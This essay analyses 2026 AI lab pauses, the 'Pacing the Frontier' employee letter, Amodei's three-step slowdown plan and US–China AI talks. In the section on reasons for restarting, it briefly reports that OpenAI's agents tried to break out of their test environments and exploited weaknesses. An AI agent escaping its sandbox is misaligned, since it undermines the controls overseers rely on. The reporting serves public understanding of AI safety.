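For about three weeks in August, OpenAI seemed to be slowing down alone. Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were then preparing to go public. But on 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

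In November it went further and paused the general release of new advanced models. This was probably the most expensive step any of the three companies took, because new releases bring in customers and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. A company about to list its shares has a strong reason to avoid a public accident, so the listing may have encouraged caution as well as haste.

Anthropic's conduct fits poorly with its own account of competition. Within nine months of giving up its promise to pause, it had paused some training and then some releases without any agreement from its competitors. The competition it had predicted in February was evidently not strong enough to prevent either step, though holding back a release slows a company's progress less than stopping research does.

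Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns. Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had no lead to lose, but it accepted the risk of losing customers.

### The reasons for restarting

In its August and September posts, OpenAI did not cite China or any American competitor as a reason to keep the pauses short or to end them. It gave technical reasons for the October restart too. Its own agents had tried to break out of their test environments and found weaknesses, which it then repaired. Outsiders have not fully confirmed that OpenAI was ready to restart. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, and in October they had not verified the repairs.

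This silence is weak evidence about domestic rivalry, because a company would be unlikely to admit that it had restarted dangerous work because it feared competition from Anthropic. It is somewhat better evidence about China. OpenAI had used China in 2025 to argue against state laws, and the argument was still popular in Washington. OpenAI could easily have used it to justify keeping a pause short, but didn't. It did acknowledge that the pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

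### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, while OpenAI was dealing with the first incident, employees of the leading American laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

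The letter's signatories wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". That phrase could refer to American rivals, Chinese ones or both. Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down, but each has a reason to continue whatever the others do. Axios added that laboratories and policymakers feared losing the lead to China, but did not attribute that fear to the letter.

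The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing AI development. A federal law would be enough to slow OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together, so the signatories presumably thought foreign developers mattered too. These means would be developed first, and a decision to use them could come later. OpenAI's statement of support, which Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future".

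Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI and one of the signatories, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

The letter overstated its case, because OpenAI showed that summer that one laboratory could stop part of its work alone. The premise that no laboratory can slow down alone is more convincing for a slowdown lasting many months.

### Amodei's three steps

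In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that "commercial incentives" could produce a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI worse. He also argued that competition from authoritarian powers meant a careful company could not simply refuse to build AI.

He proposes three steps, in order. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, to check whether it follows its own safety rules. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement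 with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Putting China last makes sense only if the American companies can slow down for a while without being overtaken. As a condition, Amodei wanted limits on China's access to chips and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also hoped that a slowdown might give safety researchers "an extra year or two". If only American companies were delayed by a year, a Chinese company seven months behind them would finish five months ahead. The Chinese company would probably slow down too, because followers learn from leaders, but a delay of a year or two is hard to defend without a bigger lead or an agreement with China.

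The New Indian Express column expresses doubt that chip limits would solve the problem. It cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader may pause while its follower sprints ahead. The column argues that this danger ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply does not end it. By the column's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

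It also points out that outsiders cannot verify a limit on how fast companies develop AI. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. For example, after its September pause, OpenAI had been training again for three weeks when it told the public.

### How Amodei's rivals and the president replied

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Hassabis also endorsed the proposal. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right". But he later added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In these replies,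 neither Altman nor Musk blamed a particular rival or proposed a different order of steps. Altman's reply carries more weight because he promised to admit evaluators.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of Amodei's timing. Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares, and a company in front gains if everyone agrees to slow down. That may explain some of Amodei's enthusiasm, but not why Hassabis and Musk, whose companies were behind, supported him. Agreeing with an essay, however, did not commit them to anything. Karpf blames the companies' competition for market share and investors' money, and he doubts that they should regulate themselves.

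Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a joint slowdown and pointed to Meta's own delay. On this view, a company can act alone despite competition, which contradicts the letter that Meta's chief scientist had signed. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounded more worried and urged researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

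Trump rejected the idea within three days, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Bessent named China as the rival and said that nothing else would matter if it took the lead. Neither offered any steps towards a slowdown. This is clearer evidence for the policy route than anything from 2025, because company leaders had asked for the government's help in slowing down and the president cited the race when he refused. But Trump also objected that an industry's leaders do not normally ask for regulation that would bankrupt them, an argument that did not depend on China.

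China's reaction was also hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance. The chip limits that were supposed to make an American slowdown safe may therefore have made the third step harder.

In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what Anthropic had already done to follow them voluntarily.

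### The US–China dialogue as a test

On 25 September the White House announced that the United States and China would hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Trump prefers to call the technology "super intelligence", the name used in the title of Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the American statement with the Chinese government's, which makes the same commitments but calls the technology AI.

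If the race with China causes American companies to relax their safety practice, they should become more careful as it eases. The dialogue between the two governments could test this, but mainly for the race's effect through policy. Officials who trust China a little more might demand more of American companies, which might then test their models for longer. The dialogue would barely affect market pressure, because Alibaba and Moonshot would still compete for the same customers however well the governments got on.

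The rivalry between the United States and China has not eased much so far. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no mention of this in any written statement. Even a binding promise about weapons would not change how long OpenAI tests a chatbot. The United States also continued to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

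Before the summit, Bessent had expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That is closer to what the companies do, but it would not oblige anyone to use the methods. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Chan also thinks Trump felt free to hold the talks because he was confident that America was ahead. If so, the fear of China may have faded before the dialogue began, which would make it harder to identify any change the dialogue caused.

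The timing of the companies' pauses makes the test even harder. OpenAI's second pause began five days before the announcement, so the dialogue cannot have caused it. Anthropic paused its releases after the announcement, but only months after the incidents that had already led it to pause some training. If companies become more careful in 2027, the incidents could be the reason instead of the dialogue. If they do not, China could still have mattered in 2025, because competition among American companies may be enough on its own to keep safety practice weak.
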